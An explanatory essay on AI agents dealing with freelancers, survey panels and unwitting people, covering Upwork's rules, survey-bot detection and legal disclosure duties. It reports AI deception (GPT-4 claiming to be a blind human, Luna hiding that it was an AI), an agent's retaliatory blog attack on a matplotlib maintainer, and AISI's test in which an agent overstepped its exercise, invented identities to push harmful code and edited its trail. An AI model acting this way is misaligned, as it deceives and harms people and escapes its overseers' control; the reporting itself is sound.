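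The owner's messages may also be shared more widely than he expects. One of Upwork's sample requests is for an agent to summarise a freelancer's client messages, which means sending them to the company that runs the model. Upwork tells participants this in the beta terms. The owner agreed to Upwork's terms, but he may not know that the analyst has connected an agent. Upwork advises users not to share confidential details with the tool unless it is appropriate, which is hard for a freelancer to follow when the details are in the client's messages.

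Agents also affect freelancers who don't use them. When a client asks Claude for help with hiring, it shows at most ten people. The system looks for public profiles with good feedback and a Job Success Score (Upwork's measure of client satisfaction) of at least 90%. A newcomer with a short record will probably find it harder to appear in these results than in an ordinary search, where the client can keep scrolling. Freelancers can't pay to appear in Claude's results, but they can stay out of them by restricting who sees their profile.

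### Agents outside the connector

The limits on binding steps apply to agents that use the connector. A browser agent such as Comet's Assistant could open the same page as the analyst and click to accept the offer. If she was already signed in, Upwork might well mistake the click for hers.

Upwork forbids agents that act in a user's account without its approval. Its *Use bots and other automation properly* bans unapproved scripts, programs and browser extensions that send requests automatically, collect data or act "faster or more frequently than a human could". The penalty is a warning, a temporary restriction or a permanent block, depending on how serious the case is and whether the user has been warned before. Developers and users who want to automate something can apply for an API key, which gives software access to Upwork's programming interface. Even with a key, they may not send proposals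 in bulk.

The definition fits older bots better than browser agents. An agent that reads one job post at a time and pauses before it clicks may be no faster than a person. Upwork does warn on the page that any extension that automates actions on its site could lead to a penalty, so a slow agent is probably still against the rules. But Upwork describes finding offenders by patterns of activity, such as pages that refresh on a timer or requests from a tab that nobody is looking at, and a careful agent might produce neither.

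Checks for those patterns also flag people who aren't using an agent. Upwork says that job-alert tools, page monitors and extensions that load results in advance can all resemble scraping. It makes no exceptions for productivity tools, and anyone who uses one again after a suspension will be suspended again. A mistaken block can do serious harm, because a freelancer who loses her account also loses her reviews, contracts and perhaps most of her income.

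The connector reduces this problem by giving honest users a permitted alternative, but it does little about dishonest ones. If clients think less of proposals with an AI label, a freelancer can ask a chatbot for the same text and paste it into Upwork by hand. Upwork wouldn't know to add a label, because no agent acted in her account.

### Work that an agent did

The label covers only what an agent writes to other users, not the work a client pays for, such as a report, logo or program. Upwork has separate rules on telling clients who made that work, and they are older and looser.

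When a freelancer asked on Upwork's forum in March 2023 about using AI, Upwork (2023) recommended being open about the tools used and noted that clients can encourage or restrict AI in a contract. Upwork tightened its terms on 10 September 2025. According to Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, they now bar freelancers from misrepresenting their work by using generative AI. Passing off AI output as one's own is a breach, particularly if the client has prohibited AI in the contract or the output infringes someone's copyright.

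That doesn't settle the ordinary case, in which the contract doesn't mention AI. Suppose the analyst has Claude write the report, checks the figures and sends it under her name. She might say that she delivered the correct report she sold, while the owner might say that he paid for her analysis. Both positions are reasonable, so a client who cares whether a freelancer uses AI this way should address it in the contract before work starts. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (Hwang, Wong and colleagues, 2026) studied how freelancers disclose AI use and what policies apply to them, and concluded that the field needs clearer guidelines.

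Even a strict rule would be hard to enforce. Upwork could see that the analyst's agent had submitted a file, but not who wrote it, because she might have done all the work herself and used the agent only to deliver it. She could also have an agent do all the work on her own computer and then upload the file by hand. The client would have to judge from the work, and if it was good, he would have little reason to ask who did it.

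Freelancer.com's approach is closer to eBay's than to Upwork's. Its user agreement has long banned automated access without the company's written permission, including access through its programming interface. Anthropic's *Connectors and plugins* lists a Fiverr connector with the description "Find and hire freelancers", which covers only the client's side. That suits Fiverr, where freelancers mostly advertise fixed services and wait for buyers, so a freelancer's agent would have fewer jobs to apply for. Upwork's connector serves both sides, so Upwork needs rules on what each side is told.

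### How much paid work agents can finish alone

A freelancer can pass off an agent's work only if the agent can do the job. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published in October 2025, tested whether agents could complete 240 real freelance projects, including 3D product models, architectural plans, animated videos, games and data analysis. The projects had taken professionals a median of about 11 hours and had a median cost of about $200.

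Each agent received the client's brief and files. Human evaluators then compared its work with what the professional had delivered, and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The best agent, Manus, met this standard on 2.5% of the projects (six out of 240). Many of the failures were basic, such as corrupt or empty files, missing parts of the job, or a house that looked different from one view to the next. Agents did better at editing audio, making simple images and writing reports.

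Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, later raised the top score to 3.75%, or nine projects. Developers have since replaced both systems, and agents have improved quickly, so the scores are a useful baseline for late 2025 but a poor guide to how many of the projects an agent could finish a year later.

The index is strict in giving an agent credit only for a complete project. An agent that does nine-tenths of a video gets none, even if a freelancer could finish the rest in an hour. But the index also makes the test easier by leaving out work that requires talking to the client, which is a large part of many freelance jobs.

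Upwork's Human+Agent Productivity Index, from November 2025, used easier work. Its researchers took more than 300 jobs that clients had posted and paid for, all with a fixed price under $500. They chose simple, clearly described jobs that an agent had a fair chance of completing. Such jobs account for less than 6% of what clients spend on Upwork.

Experienced freelancers broke each job down into a list of requirements, and checked the agent's work against it. If the work fell short, they explained why and the agent tried again. Each round of feedback took a freelancer about 20 minutes. The researchers tested three models, and the results varied widely with the type of work:

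| Model and type of work | Jobs completed alone | Jobs completed after feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, data science and analytics | 64% | 93% |
| GPT-5, engineering and architecture | 30% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, sales and marketing | 17% | 31% |

Brown told Edgecliffe-Johnson that agents alone were "highly incapable" of completing work, and that adding a freelancer raised completion rates by 70% or more. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the 64% completion rate for data work. The 70% is a relative increase, so it can sound larger than it is. GPT-5's rise from 30% to 50% is an increase of two-thirds, but half of a set of simple jobs still went unfinished.

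Upwork has a commercial interest in this conclusion. It earns money when clients pay freelancers, and Brown said in the same interview that it would soon sell the combined work of a person and an agent. A study that found agents useless, or freelancers unnecessary, would have been bad for that plan. The choice of simple jobs doesn't obviously favour Upwork, because it makes agents look better than they would on typical work. The finding that feedback helps is also plausible, since most work improves when an expert points out its faults. A client needs to know whether the freelancer could have done the job herself in little more time than she spent correcting the agent.

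OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork published on 10 November 2026, finds that demand for freelance services is shifting and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and take more hours. Both companies gain if clients believe that AI creates work for people. The larger budgets suggest that clients still pay for human help with AI, but don't show how much of each project an agent did.

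This matters most for jobs like the shop owner's weekly report, which is small, clearly described and based on data. An agent from 2025 could already finish most such jobs with a little correction, so the analyst might spend 20 minutes on work that the owner believes took her a day. If they agreed a fixed price for an accurate report, he has what he paid for, but if she bills by the hour and claims the full day, she is charging him for time she didn't work, regardless of Upwork's rules on AI.

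## Paid survey panels: agents answering as people

Survey answers are useful to the researcher who pays for them only if real people gave them. The researcher therefore can't judge them by their content alone, as a client on Upwork can when checking whether a report is accurate.

Survey panels sign up members who answer questionnaires for small payments. On Prolific, a researcher posts a study, members who qualify complete it in their own browsers, and the researcher approves each submission for payment. In *The AI agent debate in online research*, Prolific's chief executive, Bradley (2026), says the panel has more than 200,000 people. For *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), researchers paid about 500 of them the equivalent of $12 an hour. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, or MTurk, opened in 2005 and also offered tasks such as labelling data and transcribing audio, often for a few cents each (The Next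 Web, *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*, 2026). Amazon closed it on 30 September 2026, but much of the evidence about AI on panels comes from it.

Suppose a kettle maker pays 1,000 people $1.50 each to say whether they would spend $40 on a new kettle. An agent can write a sensible answer about boiling time and the handle, but it isn't a potential customer. When an agent answers, the maker pays $1.50 for a language model's guess at what a customer might write, which it could have got from a chatbot for almost nothing.

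A convincing answer from an agent can do more damage than a bad one, because the researcher has no reason to discard it. For two decades, researchers treated careful, coherent answers as good data. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (Lin, 2026) says this rule of thumb is no longer reliable. Stanford Graduate School of Business gives the example of a workplace survey on diversity, where polite answers written with AI could hide discrimination that employees would otherwise have reported.

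### Westwood's survey respondent

Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an agent that fills in online surveys. He reported the results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in 2025, in an article called *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*. He gave the agent 20 attention checks, which are questions researchers include to catch careless people and simple bots. Most tested whether it could follow an instruction or understand a short text. He ran each check 300 times, with the agent answering as a new invented person each time. It made 10 errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%.

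Other questions were meant to expose a machine. The agent never claimed to have done something impossible, such as visiting the moon. It declined 97.7% of tasks that a language model can do but hardly any survey-taker can, such as quoting the Constitution exactly. Westwood also asked it to type one number if it was human and another if it was a language model, and it gave the human answer every time.

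Completing a typical survey cost about five cents. If the survey paid $1.50, nearly 97% of the payment would be profit, before the cost of obtaining an account.

Westwood then calculated how few false responses could change a close election poll. He used seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, which averaged 1,599 respondents. Between 10 and 52 false responses would have been enough to put the other candidate ahead, and between 55 and 97 would have pushed that lead beyond the margin of error. The calculation assumes that the false respondents are already in the sample. Westwood acknowledges that an attacker would first have to create the accounts and get the panel to select them for that poll.

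Agents could also distort research without anyone intending it. Westwood repeated an experiment on whether Americans are more willing to attack a country that isn't a democracy. The agent usually guessed what the experiment was meant to show, and its support for an attack was 34 points higher when the target was not a democracy, compared with 9 points among people in an earlier study. An agent like this one would make a real effect look larger than it is, whereas careless people tend to answer at random, which makes the effect harder to see.

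Westwood did not test his agent on a live panel. In most runs the model produced its answers directly, without working through the survey's web pages, though he also showed the agent entering answers on the survey site Qualtrics. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) rightly object that completing one survey from a link is much easier than keeping an account on a managed panel, where the company can compare a member's behaviour across many studies. Their complaint that Westwood withheld his code is less fair, because he published the code that generates the answers and held back only the scripts that submit them. PNAS rejected their reply. One of the five researchers works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

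### How many responses come from agents

*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison of panels, covered 5,200 respondents recruited from 10 platforms. An automated check for signs that software was operating the browser flagged 11–16% of respondents on MTurk and at most 1% on every other platform.

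In a pilot, the check caught all 125 surveys completed by agents and flagged none of the 124 completed by people, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. With so few people in the pilot, a check that wrongly flags around 2% of humans could still have flagged none by luck. The 1% flagged on most platforms could therefore all be false alarms. Missed agents are a greater worry, because the pilot used only five kinds of agent and the check might miss others.

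The flagged responses were poor, but the language-model agents that the team ran through the same survey did better than people on nearly every measure. Gordon concludes that most of the flagged cases were old-fashioned scripted bots. That is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if the check missed capable agents. Westwood told Retraction Watch that nobody outside Prolific can verify the results, because the company has not let external researchers test its checker. Prolific paid for the study and employs Gordon.

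Academic work gives some independent support for the low figure on Prolific. Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026), in *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data*, compared online participants with agents and with people in a laboratory, and found high-quality data on some platforms but not others. *Generative Gap Filling* reports that 98% of its Prolific respondents passed a video-based check, compared with only 17% of agents in a benchmark of 240 runs. If the agents on Prolific were no better at the check than those in the benchmark, they could have made up at most about one respondent in 40. A larger share would have pulled the pass rate below 98% even if every human passed.

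*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, another preprint, reports much higher figures. Its researchers developed tests that distinguished people from three AI agents, then used them on seven platforms. Between 6% and 41% of participants failed, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. The 41% probably overestimates the share of agents, because people rushing through a survey at home may fail tests they would pass with a researcher present. However, even the best platform's 6% is more than double the in-person rate, which is hard to reconcile with a claim that agents are almost absent everywhere.

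Together, the studies suggest that agents gave at most a few per cent of the answers on Prolific in early 2026. Their results differ too much to support a figure for panels in general. Gordon's preprint appeared in April, five months before Meta launched Muse and made a capable agent available to millions of people. Gordon told Retraction Watch that he wouldn't feel confident predicting even a couple of months ahead.

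### People who ask a chatbot for help

Panel members can also answer a survey themselves and ask a chatbot for help with parts of it. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, measured how often this happens by matching people's ChatGPT histories with their Prolific records. The 408 participants, all of whom used ChatGPT at least weekly, had made 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT had answered a question or materially contributed to an answer in 7,100 of those submissions, or 1%.

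About two-thirds of the participants had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but 21 people accounted for 64% of the cases. More than half of the assisted submissions included help with a subjective question, such as one about the person's own attitudes or preferences. The true rate may be higher, since three-quarters of the participants also used other AI services, whose records the researchers didn't have. The rate across Prolific as a whole may be lower, because many members use ChatGPT less often than the participants did.

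Estimates for MTurk were far higher. A 2023 study cited by The Next Web found that up to 46% of its workers were using AI, but they were summarising research abstracts, a task that lends itself to such use. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey on MTurk and Prolific, and flagged 41 of 49 MTurk participants and 4 of 50 Prolific participants for using a language model. About 40% of the MTurk participants had closely related IP addresses, which may mean that some were working together. The samples are small, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance. MTurk's closure removes the worst case from the figures, but some of the people behind those responses may move to another panel.

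### A verified account and a verified answer

Panels have responded with identity checks and closer monitoring. Bradley says Prolific uses "bank-grade ID verification" and more than 50 screening checks. In February 2026, Prolific released the bot check that Gordon and colleagues used. If Prolific detects an agent in a study, it refunds the researcher twice what the response cost.

*The AI Bot Threat to Survey Research* describes stricter checks at CloudResearch, a rival company. Members of its Connect panel must show government ID and take a matching selfie, and its survey software records sessions, keystrokes and mouse movements. CloudResearch said in November 2025 that it had reviewed 300 million surveys over the previous year and confirmed no advanced agents. That count relies on CloudResearch's own detector, so it would leave out any agents the detector missed. A promotional video on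 the same page includes the warning that people are using AI agents to flood surveys "by the thousands", which is hard to reconcile with a count of zero.

An identity check shows that a real person opened an account, but not who answers surveys later. A member can pass the selfie test, start a study and let a browser agent complete it, or sell the account to someone else. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that Leib Litman, a researcher at CloudResearch, found Facebook posts in which people bought and sold MTurk worker IDs.

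MTurk shows how little a verified account guarantees. Amazon said in *Important updates on MTurk marketplace integrity, Worker identity and Requester tools* that every American worker had to provide official identification, which it reviewed individually. Xu and Malkin accepted only workers in the US with approval ratings above 98%, and still flagged 84% of them.

Monitoring addresses the researcher's concern more directly because it covers the session in which the answers are given. But outsiders have had little chance to test how well it detects agents. DeLuca (2026), in slides for CloudResearch, outlines a contest that would help. Judges at MIT would mix responses from 500 people with 500 runs of each competing agent, then score detection systems with equal weight on the agents they catch and the people they wrongly flag.

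### An outside test of screening

The Pew Research Center, a polling organisation that sells no panel-security product, tested three kinds of screening on an online poll of 11,114 Americans. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) describes the test, which looked for people who answer without trying, whether or not they use AI. The data are from November 2024, so they are weak evidence about today's agents, but they show the drawbacks screening can have.

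The first method used trap questions, such as whether the respondent had ever visited the International Space Station. The second used Sentry, CloudResearch's automated screening system. For the third, Pew asked respondents for their names and addresses and looked them up in a national file of registered voters. Pew then measured how many of the remaining respondents answered yes to at least 10 of 15 yes/no questions, which almost nobody could do truthfully, and how many gave an irrelevant or otherwise suspect answer to an open question.

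| Screening | Respondents removed | Said yes to 10 or more questions | Gave a suspect written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 7% | 12% |
| Trap questions | 18% | 1% | 7% |
| Sentry | 48% | 2% | 5% |
| Voter file | 64% | 12% | About 12% |

Sentry and the trap questions improved the data by similar amounts, but Sentry removed more than twice as many people, presumably including many who were answering honestly. Matching names to the voter file made the first measure worse, because it removed mostly good respondents and let through some bad ones, who may have used other people's details.

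### What honest members give up

Pew's poll also suggests that people who refuse to identify themselves can be better respondents. Of those who withheld their name and address, 3% said yes to 10 or more questions, compared with 12% of those who provided them. A passport and a selfie are harder to fake than an address, so the result may not apply to Prolific or Connect. But a panel that requires these checks will lose some careful people who value their privacy.

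A member may have to give a company her identity document and let it record how she types and moves her mouse, which is a lot to ask for $1.50. The risk to privacy is greatest in surveys on subjects such as health or sex, where people answer frankly because they expect to stay anonymous.

False accusations are rare in any one survey but add up for regular members. Gordon (2026), in *Authenticity checks*, says that Prolific's separate check for chatbot-written answers wrongly flags 0.6% of people. Participants in Sehgal and colleagues' study had each made about 1,750 submissions on average. If the check had run every time, an honest member with that record could expect about ten false flags. The real number would be much lower, since the check is optional and covers only written answers. But even a few rejections matter when researchers admit only people with approval ratings above 98%.

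Westwood warns that puzzles hard enough to stop an agent may also stop people with less education or people whose first language isn't English. Using such puzzles could therefore remove some of the people the survey was meant to represent, along with the agents.

### Who answers for a false response

The account holder is plainly responsible for the breach. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Participation Agreement* forbade workers to use robots or scripts "as a substitute for your human intelligence", or to let anyone else work in their accounts. It also held them solely responsible for everything done there. A worker who sends an agent to answer a survey intends the result, whereas Fowler never meant Operator to buy the eggs. But if the worker has sold the account, the person Amazon verified may have had nothing to do with the survey.

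The researcher bears most of the harm. Under the MTurk agreement, she could reject work for good cause but couldn't get her money back after paying. Amazon accepted no responsibility for screening workers or resolving disputes. Prolific's guarantee is more generous, but it would return only $3 for a $1.50 response, a trivial sum if the kettle maker has already built a factory line based on the survey. The guarantee also pays nothing if Prolific fails to detect the agent.

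A researcher could sue the worker for breach of contract, but is unlikely to over $1.50. Losing the account is a more realistic penalty, but someone has to notice the breach first, and researchers seldom seem to. In the study by Sehgal and colleagues, researchers approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions, about the same rate as for the rest. The instructions for 60 of the AI-assisted submissions had explicitly prohibited AI, and the researchers paid for all 60.

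Disclosure won't solve this either. Researchers would use a label like the one in Upwork's beta terms to identify and discard agents' answers, so workers who want to be paid have good reason to avoid it.

Researchers can reduce the risk by choosing their respondents more carefully. Celebi and colleagues recommend recruiting broadly for a first study, then limiting the main study to people who gave good answers. Sehgal and colleagues want panels to track each member's record across studies. In their data, excluding the 21 people with the most assisted submissions would have cut the share of such submissions from 1% to 0.4%, if anyone could have identified those people in advance. Both methods favour established members, and a previously reliable person can still hand a later survey to an agent.

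Pollsters can avoid most of the problem by recruiting respondents at random offline, because fraudsters can't volunteer for such a sample. But cheap online polls will still appear in the news. If agents distort one, the readers who believed it have no contract with the worker, the panel or the pollster.

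## Agents that deal with people who may not know it

Survey researchers know that some answers may come from software and can look for signs of it. Workers who take odd jobs through an app, applicants in phone interviews and volunteers who maintain free software may not expect to deal with an agent. If it deceives or harms them, they need someone to complain to. In a 2023 test, that would have been the team of researchers who operated the browser for the model. In July 2026, it would have been a government institute, but its agent had used invented identities, so the volunteers the agent contacted could hardly have traced the institute.

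### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

TaskRabbit is a website for hiring people to do small jobs. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the non-profit Alignment Research Center tested whether the model could get people there to do things for it. GPT-4 asked a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, and the worker asked whether it was a robot. According to OpenAI's description, quoted by Joseph Cox in Vice, GPT-4 reasoned that it should hide what it was and make up an excuse. It replied, "No, I'm not a robot," and claimed to have a vision impairment. The worker then supplied the solution. The Independent reports that OpenAI included the exchange in a 98-page report released with the model.

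The researchers helped GPT-4 a great deal. It had no browser of its own for this task, so a researcher simulated one and took the model's commands to open an address, click or type, according to the blogger thinkingaides in *Modern-day Ghost Stories*. *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4*, a critique by thinkingaides based on ARC's six-page record, found that ARC also gave GPT-4 what it needed to pay the worker. Gadget Review's *GPT-4 Lied About Being Blind to Trick a Human Worker*, a weaker source, adds that the researchers supplied login details and hints, including that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs.

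The model seems to have come up with the false answer itself, but a researcher presumably typed it into the chat. The test is therefore poor evidence of what GPT-4 could have done alone. It is also out of date, since the agents of 2026 operate a browser without that help.

The worker's position has changed less. The worker suspected the truth and asked directly, but the only answer came from the party with a reason to lie. TaskRabbit could probably have traced the account to whoever opened it, but a worker who believed the answer had no reason to complain. A duty to disclose would have worked well here, because a researcher could have read the question and stopped the false reply.

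### Two laws on disclosure

California already had a bot disclosure law at the time, in force since July 2019. It prohibits using a bot to communicate online with someone in California while intending to mislead that person about its artificial identity. The law applies only if the aim is to deceive the person in order to bring about a commercial sale or influence a vote. It defines a bot as an automated account whose actions are all, or nearly all, not the result of a person. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable under the law. The law gives the deceived person no express right to sue.

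That law would have been hard to apply to ARC's test, even if the worker was in California. The lie did help obtain a paid service. But a researcher carried out the account's actions, so the account may not have counted as a bot, and it isn't clear that anyone at ARC intended to mislead the worker.

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act is broader because it doesn't depend on a sale, a vote or an intention to deceive. Since 2 August 2026, it has required providers of AI systems intended to interact directly with people to design them so that those people learn they are dealing with AI, no later than the first interaction. It has exceptions for some law-enforcement systems and for cases where the use of AI would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. A provider that breaks the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

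A provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and offers it or puts it to use under its own name. The duty is easy to apply to a customer service chatbot, but harder to apply to an agent that works on websites for its user, such as Muse, which wrote to the buyer of Matt Robb's keyboard on Robb's behalf. A developer might argue that it intended such an agent to interact only with its user, and that the user is responsible for any strangers the agent writes to. This argument seems weak if the developer built in a feature for messaging buyers, but stronger if a general browser agent happens to find a contact form.

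### Luna and the applicants at Andon Market

Andon Labs is a startup that tests AI agents by having them run real businesses. In 2026 it took a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district and told an agent named Luna to open it, staff it and make a profit. Luna had a company credit card and a limit of $100,000, and ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). Luna manages the shop through security cameras, email, a phone line and the card, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*.

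Luna advertised for staff on Indeed, a recruitment site, and interviewed applicants with the camera off, Moneywise reports. It then hired two full-time workers. While looking for a painter on TaskRabbit, it chose the wrong entry in a drop-down menu and tried to hire one in Afghanistan. The TaskRabbit account comes from Blockchain News' *Luna AI Runs a Retail Store* (2026), which is not a strong source, though it draws on Andon Labs' own blog.

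Some applicants did not learn that their interviewer, Luna, was an AI. Luna chose not to tell applicants when it judged that doing so would hurt its chances of hiring them, according to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a summary of Andon Labs' launch post. But applicants who would be put off by this have even more reason to want to know before accepting the job.

Applicants had some reason to be suspicious. Felix Johnson, one of the two people hired, told reporters that he was wary because of AI scams. An unfamiliar employer that won't turn on its camera can look like a fraud. Disclosure might even have helped Luna with someone like Johnson, if it had included the company's name and a person he could call.

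California's bot law probably gave the applicants little protection. A job offer isn't obviously a sale of services in a commercial transaction, and a phone call may not count as online communication. The law also depends on the intention of the person using the bot, but Luna apparently made the decision to say nothing. Article 50 would be much easier to apply to a similar shop in Paris. An agent that interviews people is clearly intended to interact with them, and a company in Andon Labs' position would be the provider, so it would have to build in the disclosure rather than leave it to the agent's judgement.

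Luna's mistakes as a manager were fairly ordinary. SFist reports that Luna got the shop ready for opening day but forgot to schedule any staff. Blockchain News says the scheduling failure happened the day after the grand opening and mentions urgent emails to find cover. Luna also placed large, unnecessary orders, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. By August the shop had made sales but no profit.

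Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs the workers, with guaranteed pay and full legal protections, so their legal position is much clearer than the applicants' experience might suggest. A worker whose wages didn't arrive would have a claim against a company they could identify and contact.

That arrangement mattered in August, when Luna decided to dismiss an employee for repeated lateness. According to The Next Web, someone first had to remind Luna of its own rules. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson said the company would step in if a decision were illegal or unethical, and that he didn't think this one was. By declining to step in, the company in effect approved the dismissal. Conditions at the shop don't seem harsh. An employee told Pirate Wires that it was "the easiest job I've ever had" (*The First Human Fired by AI*, 2026).

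Andon Labs and its agent, Luna, tend to play down how much people are involved. Petersson told USA Today that Luna has "full autonomy" apart from signing the lease, but Moneywise notes that the company's operations staff still approve significant purchases. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's voice, claims that the agent makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and consults a "Board" when it gets stuck. Andon Labs is responsible either way, because Luna has no money or legal standing of its own, so a worker or supplier with a grievance has to go to the company.

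Applicants Luna rejected are in a weaker position than the people it hired. California's rules against job discrimination have expressly covered automated hiring systems since October 2025, so a rejected applicant could bring a complaint against Andon Labs. But applicants who thought a person had made the decision would have no reason to ask how software had made it, so disclosure would have been useful to them even after the interview.

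### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh, an engineer, helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts in the Python programming language. Maintainers are volunteers who decide which changes go into the code. They work on GitHub, a site where programmers store code and propose changes through "pull requests".

In February 2026, an account named crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) describes the proposal as clearly AI-generated. The account's profile also displayed crab, shrimp and lobster emoji, which people associate with OpenClaw, free software for running one's own agent. Shambaugh closed the proposal.

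Shambaugh explains his two reasons in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. matplotlib requires a person to be involved in any new code, which limits the work that falls on its volunteers. He had also set this task aside for beginners, and had spent longer writing it up than it would have taken to fix the problem himself. The maintainers later decided that the improvement wasn't worth accepting, whoever wrote it.

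The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking Shambaugh by name. He says the post contained obvious factual errors. He estimates that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked directly to its blog. That figure is only an impression, but it suggests that the post did him some harm.

Shambaugh knew that he was dealing with an agent, and this was part of the reason he turned it down, so a duty to disclose it would not have helped him. A clear label on each post might have helped readers who reached the blog through a link. But neither he nor anyone else knew who was running the agent, Rathbun. He contrasts this with the news site Ars Technica, which covered the story using quotations that an AI tool had invented and attributed to him. Ars Technica admitted the error and its reporter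 apologised. Readers knew whom to blame and could put pressure on the publication.

### What is known about Rathbun's owner

The owner came forward anonymously about six days after the attack. In a statement that Shambaugh quotes, the owner called the agent "a kind of social experiment" in fixing bugs in scientific software. It ran on a virtual machine with its own accounts, away from the owner's personal data. The owner also switched it between models from several companies, so that no single company could see everything it was doing. Whatever its purpose, this set-up made the owner harder to find and the models' developers less likely to notice a problem.

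By this account, the owner barely supervised the agent. When it reported that someone had commented on its work, the owner usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The owner denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it went up. After the agent reported the angry reaction, the owner told it to "act more professional". The owner didn't explain in the statement why the agent kept running for another six days. In one line, read literally, the owner admits telling the agent what to say, but in context the owner seems to have meant "did not".

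The agent's behaviour may have been partly due to its "soul document", a plain-English file that sets an OpenClaw agent's personality. Rathbun's copy described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down", as well as one not to be an asshole. OpenClaw agents can rewrite this file themselves, and the owner claimed not to know when some of the more combative lines had appeared.

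Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without instructions, a 20% chance that the owner directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. Some of the best evidence is the account's activity on GitHub. According to Shambaugh, the account worked continuously for 59 hours, at regular intervals day and night, and the attack appeared eight hours in. No person works like that, but an owner could have sent a one-line instruction during those hours, and nobody outside has seen the private messages. The owner also has an interest in playing down any part in the attack, so 75% seems about as high as the evidence allows.

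### What GitHub could do

GitHub doesn't allow bots to register accounts. Under the terms that took effect on 27 April 2026, GitHub permits a "machine account" for automated tasks, but a person must set it up, accept the terms and take responsibility for what it does. An older copy of GitHub's terms contains the same rule, so it very probably applied to Rathbun in February.

The rule makes the owner responsible but doesn't reveal who the owner is. A person needs only a valid email address to open a free account, and giving a real name is optional. GitHub can remove content that breaks its rules and close the account behind it. The files for Rathbun's blog seem to have been on GitHub too, so GitHub could probably have taken down the post. Shambaugh asked GitHub not to delete the account because he wanted to preserve a public record. The account was no longer active by the time he wrote about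 the owner's statement.

Shambaugh could have tried to learn more through the courts. In the US, a person can sue an unknown defendant and ask a judge to order a website to hand over its information about them, which might be an email address and some connection records. This costs money, and a throwaway address might not identify anyone. He would have had little chance of winning a suit against GitHub, because federal law generally protects websites from liability for what their users post.

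GitHub could require everyone to give a real name, but that would also affect the many people who have good reasons to write software anonymously. An identifier that GitHub or a court could trace to an agent's owner would have been more useful to Shambaugh than a label, and less intrusive than a public name.

### The false identities in AISI's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that studies the capabilities and risks of advanced AI models. In July 2026 it was testing agents on hacking exercises, such as finding protected data on a simulated network. It ran the exercises 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took unauthorised action on the live Internet, directed at real people and organisations.

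AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5, which AISI used in 43 of the runs, took 17 of these actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, used in 35, took the other two in a single run. Most of the 19 were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

In the most serious part of that effort, the agent tried to get harmful code accepted into an open-source project. It researched the maintainers, invented several people and used them to press a real maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

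The conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents Internet access so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters meant to prevent misuse. The public can't obtain the models without these filters. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat going outside the exercise as the only way to solve the challenge. The faulty prompt doesn't fully explain what happened, because agents also went outside the exercise in some runs with correct instructions. AISI cautions that it saw only a few events and can't say how likely they would be elsewhere.

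The maintainer had little chance of knowing who was behind the request, because the agent had created the identities to hide that. Ordinary caution about unfamiliar code was a better defence than trying to work out whether the people were real. GitHub might have removed the accounts after a complaint, but it probably would not have traced them to AISI. According to a passage Willison quotes from AISI's technical report, the agent had created a GitHub account itself. GitHub's rule about machine accounts depends on a person accepting the terms and answering for what the account does, but nobody had accepted them in this case.

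The people affected learned the truth because AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July. The team stopped the runs within about an hour. AISI then told GitHub, which confirmed that some of the actions had broken its terms, and the two worked together to notify the users the agent had contacted. AISI also plans to have METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, review the incident independently. For now, the public has to rely mainly on AISI's account. AISI declined interview requests, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

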